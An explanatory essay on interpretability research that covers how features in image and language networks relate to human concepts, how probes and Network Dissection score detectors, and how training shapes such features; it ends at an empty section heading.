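# How closely features inside neural networks match human concepts

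## Layers, activations and concepts

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. Training adjusts the weights, the multipliers in these computations, until the outputs are good enough. Nobody decides what the numbers computed between input and output should stand for. People design how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note at the start of *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of the field.

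Even so, some of those numbers rise and fall with things that people have words for. One number deep inside an image network goes up when the picture contains a dog's head. A combination of numbers inside a language model goes up when the model is about to refuse a request. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, relies heavily on such matches. They matter in practice because people want to read or monitor a model through concepts they chose, such as "pedestrian" or "deception". Training did not require the network to represent those concepts, so people have to measure how well anything inside it matches them.

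### An image in a convolutional network

VGG-16 is an older image network of a standard design. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a copy trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "ski resort" or "runway". Suppose a photograph of a runway goes in. It arrives as a grid of pixels, and the first layer slides a set of small filters across that grid. A filter is a little block of weights. At each position the network multiplies the values under the filter by these weights, adds up the results, and replaces a negative total with zero:

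activation = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

The a's are the values under the filter, the w's are its weights and b is a constant. Applying one filter across the whole image produces a map of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The filter is called a neuron or unit, and its value at each position is its activation there. The second layer applies its own filters to the first layer's maps, and so on through 13 convolutional layers. The last of these has 512 units, so each region of the runway photograph has a list of 512 activations, called the layer's activation vector for that region. Three more layers then combine all the regions into one score per scene category, and the category with the highest score is the network's answer.

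Units in different layers respond to different things. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, counted the units that human raters found interpretable in AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers. In the first layer, 55 of the 57 such units matched colours or textures, while in the fifth, 114 of 194 matched whole objects. Later units detect objects by combining earlier units. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced the weights of another image network, InceptionV1, and found a dog-head unit that combines units for eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

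### A sentence in a transformer

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude use a design called the transformer. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. The layers then update the vector at each token position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). This vector has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far.

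The layers come in pairs. An attention layer moves information between positions. For the position of "bank", each of its heads assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, takes a weighted mix of what those positions hold, and adds the mix to the stream at "bank". In this way a trace of "rowed" can reach "bank" and favour the river over the branch office. Next comes the MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of them, and multiplies by a second matrix to bring the list back to the stream's size. The numbers in the middle are the MLP's neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Leaving out a rescaling step, one pair of layers does this to a stream vector h:

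h′ = h + Attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

According to *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024), GPT-2 Small repeats the pair 12 times, with 12 attention heads each time, and has 117 million parameters. Researchers still study this 2019 model because it is small. After the last pair, a final matrix turns the stream vector at the last token, "and", into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The model predicts the next token by converting these scores to probabilities. Elhage and colleagues show that without any layers, the model can predict only from the current token. It can still predict "Obama" after "Barack", but it can't use an earlier mention of rowing to predict what follows "bank".

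The nonlinear function in an MLP acts on each neuron separately, which gives the individual neuron a role of its own, but no such function acts on each coordinate of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one rotated the stream, replacing every coordinate with a blend of the old ones, and adjusted the matrices that read from and write to it, the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate, such as the 300th, to mean anything. Researchers who work on the stream look instead at directions, which are weighted combinations of coordinates. Projecting an activation vector onto a direction gives a single number, just as a neuron does.

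### Features, concepts and detectors

The word "feature" has no settled meaning. Olah and colleagues define it as a scalar function of the input, or any rule that gives one number per input, and in practice they mean a neuron or a direction. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use it for any subspace of a layer's representation, and leave what the subspace represents to be settled by evidence. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a feature must both predict a concept and have a causal effect on how the model expresses it.

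The looser definition is more useful for studying how well features match human concepts, because the stricter one makes a good match part of what "feature" means. Under the looser definition, a feature is a number computed from a layer by a neuron, a direction or an entry in a dictionary that a second network has learned. It may match a human concept closely, loosely or not at all. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) usefully distinguishes a feature's vector, which specifies where in the layer the feature lies, from its activation, which measures how strongly the feature is present in a given input.

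A human-interest concept is a category that people name in advance and want detected. For example, Zhou and colleagues assembled a list of 1,197 concepts, from colours and materials to objects and scenes, each corresponding to an English word. They acknowledge that a unit gets a poor score if it responds to something sensible that is missing from the list. Barez and colleagues use "concept" more broadly to mean a reusable piece of information inside a model, which need not have a human name.

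People can name a concept without defining it. Most people agree on which pixels belong to a dog, but for "deception" someone must decide whether to include bluffing in a card game, white lies, and true statements meant to mislead. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe that a search for a chosen concept can succeed only where people have defined it precisely enough to label good data.

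A concept detector is a feature whose activation people treat as a sign that a concept is present. They usually also pick a threshold and count any activation above it as a detection. Researchers find some detectors by starting from a neuron and looking for what activates it, and others by starting from a concept and looking for a feature that matches it. In both cases, people assign the concept to the feature, which may also respond to other things. For example, one InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

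### Present, carried by one feature, or used

The claim that a network "has" a dog feature can mean several things, and people often treat evidence for one meaning as evidence for another.

Saying that a layer represents the concept "dog" may mean that its activations contain enough information to tell whether an image shows a dog. The usual test is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations of labelled examples and try it on new ones. If the probe succeeds, the activations correlate with the label, though perhaps only because they track something else that tends to accompany it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes meant to detect truth inside language models. These probes did badly on negated statements, even after training that included other negated statements, so they had probably picked up something that merely correlates with truth.

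A stronger claim is that one feature carries the information. In the VGG-16 network studied by Bau and colleagues, unit 150 of the last convolutional layer responds to airplanes, although the training labels included "airfield" and "hangar" but never "airplane". With a fixed threshold, this unit alone distinguished airplanes from other objects in a different image collection with 85.6% balanced accuracy, which weights the two groups equally. A layer can also contain information that no single unit carries. Zhou and colleagues showed this by rotating a layer's representation, so that each new coordinate was a blend of the old units. The rotated version distinguished images just as well, but the match between single coordinates and concepts broke down.

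A network may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained small language networks on artificial data containing a property that was random noise with respect to the task. A probe could still recover that property well above chance. The networks had encoded it incidentally, so a probe's accuracy is weak evidence of what a network relies on.

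Testing whether a network uses a feature requires intervening on it. Bau and colleagues forced chosen units in VGG-16 to output zero and measured how well the network could still tell ski resorts from other scenes. The four units that mattered most detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four units, out of 512, reduced accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but reduced accuracy across all 365 scene types only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The network clearly depends on these units to recognise ski resorts. A natural interpretation is that it depends on them because they detect snow and mountains, but the experiment doesn't establish this, since zeroing a unit also removes its responses to anything other than the concept it is named for.

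Joshi and colleagues make the same distinctions for a language model's refusals. If a layer's activations predict whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but this doesn't show whether the layer produces the refusal. If changing the activations changes the refusals, then the activations have a causal effect under the conditions tested. Neither result identifies *the* refusal mechanism. They cite cases in which a probe detects a concept with high accuracy, but shifting the model's activations along the probe's direction doesn't reliably change its behaviour.

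### Counting a detector's errors

People can test a detector, however it arose, by running it on labelled cases and counting its correct and incorrect results. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images contain dogs, and a dog detector flags 9 of those 10 along with 50 images without dogs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No dog | 50 | 940 | 990 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of cases without the concept that it flags, here 50 out of 990, or about 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true. It is only 9 out of 59, or about 15%, even though recall is high and the false-positive rate is low.

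The culprit is the base rate, which is how common the concept is in the data being scanned. Only 1% of these images show a dog, so even a small error rate on the other 99% swamps the true detections. Write r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and b for the base rate. Of all the images, a fraction r·b are dogs that the detector flags, and a fraction f·(1−b) are other images that it flags by mistake. Precision is the first as a share of the two together:

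precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1−b))

The same detector's precision depends on how many of the images show dogs. If half do, precision rises to about 95%. If only one in 10,000 does, fewer than one alarm in 500 is correct. At the original base rate of 1%, with recall still at 90%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for even half the alarms to be correct.

Unit 150's score of 85.6% is a balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of negatives that a detector correctly rejects. If the unit errs at the same rate on positives and negatives, its recall is 85.6% and its false-positive rate is 14.4%. In a collection where one image in a hundred shows an airplane, its precision would then be below 6%, meaning that fewer than 6% of the images it flagged would show one. The unit is still remarkable evidence that a network can form an airplane detector without airplane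 labels, but it would work poorly for searching a photo archive.

All these figures depend on the threshold. Lowering it raises recall, but also the false-positive rate. The AUROC is a common way to score a detector without fixing a threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random true case scores above a random false one. For example, if two dog images score 5 and 2, and three other images score 3, 1 and 0, the dog scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a dog with a non-dog, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that ranks at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

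The AUROC compares one true case with one false case at a time, so it does not depend on how rare the concept is. If the dog detector's score is simply whether it flags an image, and ties count as half, its AUROC is about 0.92 on the same 1,000 images, even though 50 of the 59 images it flagged had no dog.

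## How training produces features that resemble human concepts

A network can form an airplane detector without airplane labels. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are on the training examples. At each step, the training program computes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. Nothing in this procedure, called gradient descent, refers to concepts. The network usually learns a distinction such as "has wings" because making it lowers the loss.

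### From the loss back to earlier layers

The last layer of a classifier is linear. It has a weight vector w_c for each class c, takes the dot product of w_c with the final activation vector h as the score for that class, and converts the scores into probabilities p_c. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the correct class receives. Its gradient with respect to h is

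Σ (p_c − y_c) w_c

where the sum runs over all classes and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Gradient descent therefore changes the earlier weights so that h moves towards the weight vector of the correct class, and away from those of classes that wrongly received probability. Every dog photograph gets a push along the same vector. After enough pushes, most of the dogs lie on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations and most other things lie on the other side. Classes that a flat boundary can divide are linearly separable.

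The loss applies this pressure directly only at the last layer. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) pointed out that any linear separability in earlier layers is a by-product, and they measured it in ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. They trained a separate linear probe on the output of each of the network's 16 blocks. A probe on the raw pixels got 99% of new images wrong. The error fell to 88% after the third block, 77% after the eighth, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last.

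The later blocks put the information in a photograph's pixels into a form that a linear classifier can use, but they can't add to it. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a printout of the bytes in the image file. The printout holds more information, but only the picture would let a person recognise the danger in time to react. Some of the improvement comes without training. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

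### Broad distinctions come first

The gradient also affects the order in which a network learns distinctions. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) works out this order exactly for a very simple case. The network receives an item, such as a canary, a salmon, an oak or a rose, and predicts whether it can move, fly or swim and whether it has bark or petals. It has two weight matrices with no nonlinear function between them, so its output for an input x is W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same output, but the learning process would be different.

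The training data amount to a table of which items go with which properties. Singular value decomposition splits this table into modes. Each mode pairs a contrast among items with a contrast among properties, and its singular value s measures how much of the table it accounts for. One mode separates the canary and the salmon from the oak and the rose, and pairs that contrast with the property "can move". Modes with smaller singular values separate the canary from the salmon and the rose from the oak.

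If the weights start small and random, the network learns each mode independently. Its strength a in the network grows as

da/dt = (2/τ) · a · (s − a)

where τ depends on the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because the gradient for each matrix contains the other matrix as a factor, and both are close to zero. It then speeds up, and it stops when a reaches s. Getting from a small starting value ε to within ε of s takes a time of

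t = (τ/s) · ln(s/ε)

Suppose "animal or plant" has s = 3, a distinction between two species has s = 1, and both start at 0.01. The table shows what share of its final strength each distinction has reached.

| Time (in units of τ) | Animal or plant (s = 3) | Species (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 3% |
| 1 | 57% | 7% |
| 2 | almost 100% | 36% |
| 3 | almost 100% | 80% |
| 4 | almost 100% | 97% |

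The formula gives a learning time of 1.9τ for the broad distinction and 4.6τ for the narrow one, which is 2.4 times as long. The ratio would be 3 without the logarithm, and it approaches 3 as the starting weights shrink. A network with a single weight matrix learns both distinctions at nearly the same time, so the delay between them comes from depth. The delay also causes temporary errors. Partway through training, the network predicts that a salmon can fly, because it has learned that salmon and canaries are both animals but has barely begun to separate fish from birds.

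Some categories never get learned. Saxe and colleagues considered categories hidden in noisy data, where n of the N items tend to share m of the M properties. Whether the network finds such a category depends on its coherence,

C = SNR · nm / √(NM)

Here SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)), where p is the chance that a member of the category has one of the category's properties and q is the chance that any other item has any given property. If the coherence C is 1 or less, the network learns nothing of the category. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items that share 40 properties has a coherence of about 1.26, which is high enough for the network to learn it. A category of 30 items that share 30 properties has a coherence of only 0.71, so the network doesn't learn it. This partly explains the resemblance to human concepts, because people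 also name coherent groups, such as dogs, more readily than incoherent ones, such as things that are red and can't swim.

The exact solution applies only to linear networks, but Saxe and colleagues compare it with an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network. That network also separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and individual items last.

### Detectors for things nobody labelled

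The network that Saxe and colleagues analysed had to predict properties that people had listed. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, looked instead for concepts that were missing from the labels. They studied a network trained on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, and compared it with one of the same design trained on 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet's object categories.

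"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" compared a network trained to classify scenes with one trained to classify objects. To find out what the scene network needed to recognize a scene, the researchers took photographs it classified correctly and repeatedly deleted the region that mattered least, until the classification failed. The reduced images kept the bed in 87% of bedrooms, the bookcase in 96% of bookstores and paintings in 81% of art galleries. The researchers then showed paid workers the 60 image regions that activated each unit most strongly, and asked them to name a common theme and mark the regions that didn't fit. In both networks, about 60% of the units in each layer had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of the regions. The scene network had more units for whole objects, while the object network had more for parts of objects.

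Objects help a network tell scenes apart, and the same object can appear in many kinds of scene, so one bed detector can help identify several categories. However, the workers saw only the strongest activations, so their judgements don't show how many beds a unit misses or what else activates it weakly.

A similar thing happened in a network that only predicted text. In 2017, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next character. One of its 4,096 units came to track whether the review so far was positive or negative, although the training included no sentiment labels. Pleased and angry customers use different words, so tracking sentiment improves the predictions. When the researchers held this "sentiment neuron" at a high or low value while the network generated text, the reviews came out positive or negative.

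### Why language models favour directions

A modern language model also ends in a linear layer. The score of each token is the dot product of its output vector u with the final activation vector h, which represents the context. The difference between two scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds between two tokens:

ln [P(king) / P(queen)] = (u_king − u_queen) · h

Contexts about a man raise the odds of "king" against "queen" and of "he" against "she". Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, showed that when the context vectors stay fixed, gradient descent finds output vectors for which the differences between words' scores match the log-odds in the training data. Many sets of vectors could do this, and *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that gradient descent tends toward those in which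 a concept such as gender corresponds to a single direction.

This happens roughly because each update to an output vector is a weighted sum of context vectors. Contexts in which "king" and "queen" are equally likely push both output vectors the same way, so their contributions cancel when one vector is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference points from contexts about women towards contexts about men. The same calculation for "he" and "she" gives nearly the same direction. The paper proves a result of this kind for a simplified part of the problem with fixed context vectors, and argues that training both sets of vectors together also tends to line them up.

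The proofs concern the final step of a simplified model. The preference could plausibly extend to earlier layers of a transformer, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, which is the input to the last matrix. But later layers can also transform what earlier layers added.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah proposes that features are linear if they combine by addition and each becomes more intense as its vector gets longer. A linear feature may still need more than one dimension. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the days of the week may form a continuous loop instead of seven separate directions. A probe for Tuesday alone would still find a direction for it.

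Word statistics also influence how these directions relate to one another. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, used WordNet, a hand-built database that places "owl" under "bird" and "bird" under "animal". They confirmed that words closer together in this tree occur near each other more often in text. For an idealised tree, they proved that the strongest contrasts among the resulting word vectors separate the broadest branches, such as animals and plants, and that weaker ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The output vectors of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, follow the same pattern. This result ranks contrasts by their strength in a trained model, whereas Saxe and colleagues derived the order in which a network learns distinctions during training. A model can therefore acquire a hierarchy that resembles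 the human one from patterns of word co-occurrence in text written by people.

### Watching concepts form

Two studies from 2026 examine this process in real language models. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) studied 19 training snapshots of two small Pythia models. They chose 12 properties of words, including part of speech, type of named entity and how common a word is. At each snapshot, they trained probes to find the directions for each property and calculated how much of the loss gradient fell along those directions. They then corrected for what random directions would capture and for what probes could achieve by memorising arbitrary labels. The resulting measure, which they call Concept Energy, is high when small changes along a concept's directions have an unusually large effect on the loss.

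For properties with discrete labels, Concept Energy mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 of a 143,000-step training run. Whether this came before the steepest rise in the probe's performance depends heavily on which moment one counts. The first clear peak came before that rise for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 of 12 in the larger one, which would fit the idea that the loss acts on a concept before the concept becomes readable. The counts fall to 8 and 7 if one uses the highest peak, and to 4 and 4 if one uses the point at which half of the total energy has accumulated.

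Wang and colleagues also compared the internal measures with behaviour for one skill, making a verb agree with its subject. In the smaller model, the probe improved fastest around step 297 and Concept Energy peaked around step 357, too close together to tell which came first. The model's own choices between correct and incorrect sentences improved fastest later, around step 1,414. The probe's earlier improvement may partly reflect a shortcut rather than information about which noun is the subject. A baseline that used only the last word before the verb was right 85% of the time, and the probe, which reached 93%, passed that level only after roughly 1,000 steps.

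Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, followed concepts through the layers of finished models instead of through training. They trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. Then they replaced the model's MLP layers with an approximation made of many features, only a few of which are active at once, and traced which features raised a probe's score on a given prompt. They also traced which features led to the model's next token.

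In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that appeared only in the toxicity probe's trace cut the probe's average score from 103 to 41 without changing any predicted tokens. Removing the features that appeared only in the predicted token's trace changed the token every time and left the probe's score at 102. For example, a model can represent a quotation as toxic and still continue the surrounding news report with a harmless word. The next-token loss can still reward representing the toxicity, because attention can carry that information to later positions.

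The separation is less clean than these figures suggest. Palit and colleagues chose features that appeared in only one of the two traces, which makes separate effects likely. Removing the features common to both traces lowered the toxicity score by 66 points and changed 38% of the tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features specific to the truthfulness probe had almost no effect on its score.

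### Do different learners arrive at the same categories?

If the structure of the data determines which distinctions a network learns, different networks, and perhaps people, should learn similar ones. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed a general version of this idea, called the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction here is a summary that discards most details of a thing and keeps what helps to predict its effects on everything else. An astronomer can treat a star as a point with a mass, because the arrangement of its gas makes almost no difference to the orbits of its planets. The hypothesis is that the world allows relatively few such summaries, so a wide range of learners will find the same ones.

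The best evidence comes from comparing networks. Olah and colleagues argued in *Zoom In* that similar features and circuits recur in different image networks, and later work on "Rosetta neurons" found units for the same visual concepts in models with different designs, tasks and training data. Saxe and colleagues give a theoretical reason. In the networks they analyzed, two networks trained on the same data must represent the same items as similar if both solve the task with the smallest possible weights, even if no neuron in one matches a neuron in the other. Networks that start from large random weights can learn the same task but represent different items as similar.

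The usual objection is that a learner's categories depend on what it has seen and what it needs to do. People who have never met snow, for example, are unlikely to have a concept of it. Supporters reply that such people would recognise snow as a distinct kind of thing as soon as they saw some, and that the hypothesis requires only this. The reply is more convincing for snow than for values, because human cultures still differ in their values even when they have plenty of contact. Agreement between networks is also weak evidence of agreement with people, who learn from moving scenes and act in them.

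Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made a more easily tested claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, arguing that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. Their main evidence is that larger vision and language models are more alike in which items they place close together. They measured this with 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten images that a vision model placed nearest to it, and for its caption, the ten captions that a language model placed nearest. The score is the average overlap between the two sets of ten.

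The agreement is real but modest. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with one pair of models and found an overlap of 13.5%, against about 1% by chance. When they enlarged the pool to 15 million images and captions, the overlap fell to 0.8%. In a pool that large, a vision model can match a photograph of a car to another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Pairs of vision models, or of language models, kept an overlap of 35% to 62% in the larger pools. The overlap between images and text held steady only when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the pool. Lengthening the captions to as many as 500 words closed only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

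Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that a network's size can inflate its similarity scores. Wider networks score higher by chance on global measures, which compare all distances at once, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. They corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions and counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled pairs produced. On one global measure, this correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by the overlap of near neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. They suggest that networks converge on which things are close together, but not on how far apart they are.

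*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) defends part of the original claim against both groups. Enlarging the pool brings the tenth-nearest neighbour closer, which makes the same test stricter and explains at least part of the collapse that Koepke and colleagues found. The correction by Gröger and colleagues adjusts the best match over all layers, so it can remove a real trend. For one model family, it changed a correlation of 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, the calibrated trend kept its sign. They regard global convergence as an open question.

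A more basic objection comes from philosophy. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that matching patterns don't establish what either network's activations represent, since both could follow the same accidental correlation. It proposes looking at how a representation functions within the whole system. The objection is particularly relevant to human concepts because captions, and to some extent the choice of what to photograph, already reflect human categories, so two networks can agree because people arranged both sets of data. Agreement on broad categories holds up in all of these tests, so it is reasonable to expect a usable "dog" feature in a new network. This agreement is much weaker support for expecting a "deception" feature, because people disagree about what counts as deception.

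### What training can leave out

None of these results guarantees that a network will learn a particular concept. A distinction that doesn't lower the loss may still leave traces in the activations, but gradient descent doesn't specifically favour making it easy to read. For example, the scene network needed to detect beds to recognise bedrooms, but whether a bed was comfortable didn't affect any label. In the model of Saxe and colleagues, a category whose coherence is too low goes unlearned even if it would improve the predictions slightly.

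A network can also fail to learn a useful concept when an easier cue predicts the same label. As the gradient at the start of this section shows, the push on the activations is proportional to the remaining error, p_c − y_c. Suppose every photograph labelled "ferry" in the training data shows open water, and hardly any others do. A network that detects water may soon give the right answer a probability of 0.98. The remaining error is then 0.02, so the push to learn the shape of a ferry is 25 times weaker than it was when the probability was 0.5. The network can finish training with an excellent score and no ferry detector, and nobody will notice until it is tested on a photograph of a ferry out of the water, such as one in dry dock.

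## Scoring a single neuron against a labelled concept

To find out whether a network has a ferry detector, people can outline the ferries in a set of photographs and check whether any neuron is active mainly inside the outlines. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automates this check for photographs that have already been outlined. It compares every unit in a convolutional network with every concept on a long list, and scores each pair by how much the unit's most active regions overlap with the areas outlined for that concept.

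### From an activation map to a score

The outlines come from Broden, a dataset that combines five annotated image collections and supplies the 1,197 concepts mentioned earlier. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Texture and scene labels apply to whole images.

For a unit in the fifth and last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the procedure has four steps:

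1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map, a grid of 13 by 13 values for each image.
2. Pool all these values and find the threshold T that only the top 0.5% exceed. Each unit gets its own threshold, so a unit with generally large activations has no advantage.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image, filling in the values between grid points by interpolation. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches T form the unit's mask, M.
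4. Compare M with L, the set of pixels labelled with a given concept, by dividing the area they share by the area they cover together.

The result is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The sums include all images that have labels of the relevant type, such as textures. Each unit gets the label of the concept that gives it the highest IoU, and it counts as a detector if that IoU exceeds 0.04. A layer's overall score is the number of distinct concepts its detectors cover, so ten units that detect dogs add only one to the score.

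A cut-off of 0.04 is low. Suppose the mask and the concept cover equal areas and share a fraction s of that area. Their union is then 2 − s times the area of either one, so

IoU = s / (2 − s)

which reaches 0.04 when s is about 0.077. A unit can therefore count as a dog detector when only 8% of its mask lies on dogs and the mask covers only 8% of the dog pixels. Its precision and recall, counted pixel by pixel, are both 8%. Even the 30 units that Bau and colleagues chose to display on the project's website score only 0.058 to 0.293, which on the same assumption means a shared area of 11% to 45%.

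The cut-off is easier to defend as a test of whether a unit and a concept are related at all, since a randomly placed mask would score no more than about 0.005 on average, whatever the concept. Scores for concepts that fill many pixels are also limited, because a mask covers only about 0.5% of all positions. If sky filled 10% of the pixels, a mask lying entirely within the sky would score only about 0.05. Bau and colleagues report that moving the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The count is therefore useful for comparing networks, but a unit that passes may still detect its concept poorly.

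### How people rated the labels

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed paid raters 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had looked at the same units in an earlier study. The test covered only units that raters had already found interpretable.

| AlexNet layer | Interpretable units | Raters accepted the human label | Raters accepted the Network Dissection label |
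|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The 71% of interpretable units in the fifth layer amounts to about 138 units, a little over half the layer. Zhou and colleagues report that the automatic labels did better there for objects (75%) than for textures (39%). The result in the first layer was poor partly because Broden has too few colours and textures to describe what most of the units there respond to. In other cases, the automatic label was a different kind of description from the one people gave. The procedure labelled one unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines". This matters to anyone who wants to find crosswalks, because a unit that responds to horizontal lines may also respond to window blinds.

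### Neurons compared with other directions

A neuron is only one of infinitely many directions in a layer, and it may not match a concept any better than the others do. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared individual units in high layers with random combinations of units, largely by looking at the images that scored highest on each, and found no difference. They suggested that the layer's whole space of activations carries the meaning. If so, a neuron labelled "dog" isn't special, because a random direction would usually look like a detector for something too.

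Bau and colleagues tested this idea with the rotation mentioned earlier, applied to the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer. They multiplied each activation vector f(x) by a random orthogonal matrix Q, which turns the axes without changing any distances or angles. If g is the rest of the network, then

g(QᵀQ f(x)) = g(f(x))

so a network that first undoes the rotation gives exactly the same answers as before. Yet the rotated layer had 80% fewer distinct detectors. Smaller rotations removed fewer of them. Zhou and colleagues found a drop in two more copies of AlexNet, and also checked that a network could learn from a rotated layer without being given Q. After they retrained the later layers, accuracy on scenes was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

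The two studies reached different conclusions partly because they used different criteria for a match. Some directions in the rotated layer looked like convincing head detectors in their top images, but had a lower IoU over the whole dataset than the original head unit. Many directions can look coherent in a handful of top images.

The advantage of neurons also depends on training. Adding batch normalisation, a step that rescales each layer's activations, left AlexNet's accuracy almost unchanged but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Deeper designs had more detectors in these experiments, but *Mechanistic Interpretability*, which summarises later work, reports that single units in image models do not become easier to interpret as models and datasets grow, and may become harder. Retraining can also change a unit's concept. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an object-recognition network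 to recognise scenes, only 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer kept their concept, and one unit switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls.

Neurons do better than random directions, but Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* that principal components are better still. The first principal component of a layer is the direction along which its activations vary most. Each later component is the direction, at right angles to all the earlier ones, that captures the most remaining variation. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 neurons, 42 principal components account for 80% of the variance, while it takes 2,782 single neurons to account for the same share.

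That comparison favours principal components by design, because no other 42 directions could account for more of the variance, but it does show that the layer's activity is spread over a large share of its neurons. A user study by Dey and colleagues is more relevant to interpretability. They made a row of pictures for successive points along each component or neuron, and showed 22 people the row beside a shuffled copy. On average, people were better at picking out the ordered row for components than for neurons in every layer of AlexNet.

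People can see that a row of pictures changes gradually without being able to name what changes, so the study doesn't measure how well a direction matches a human concept. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) trained directions to group similar image regions, then labelled them with Network Dissection. On measures of how well directions match concepts, these often scored substantially better than principal components. People who already know which concept they want can also fit a combination of neurons to labelled examples of it.

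### The Monarch butterfly unit

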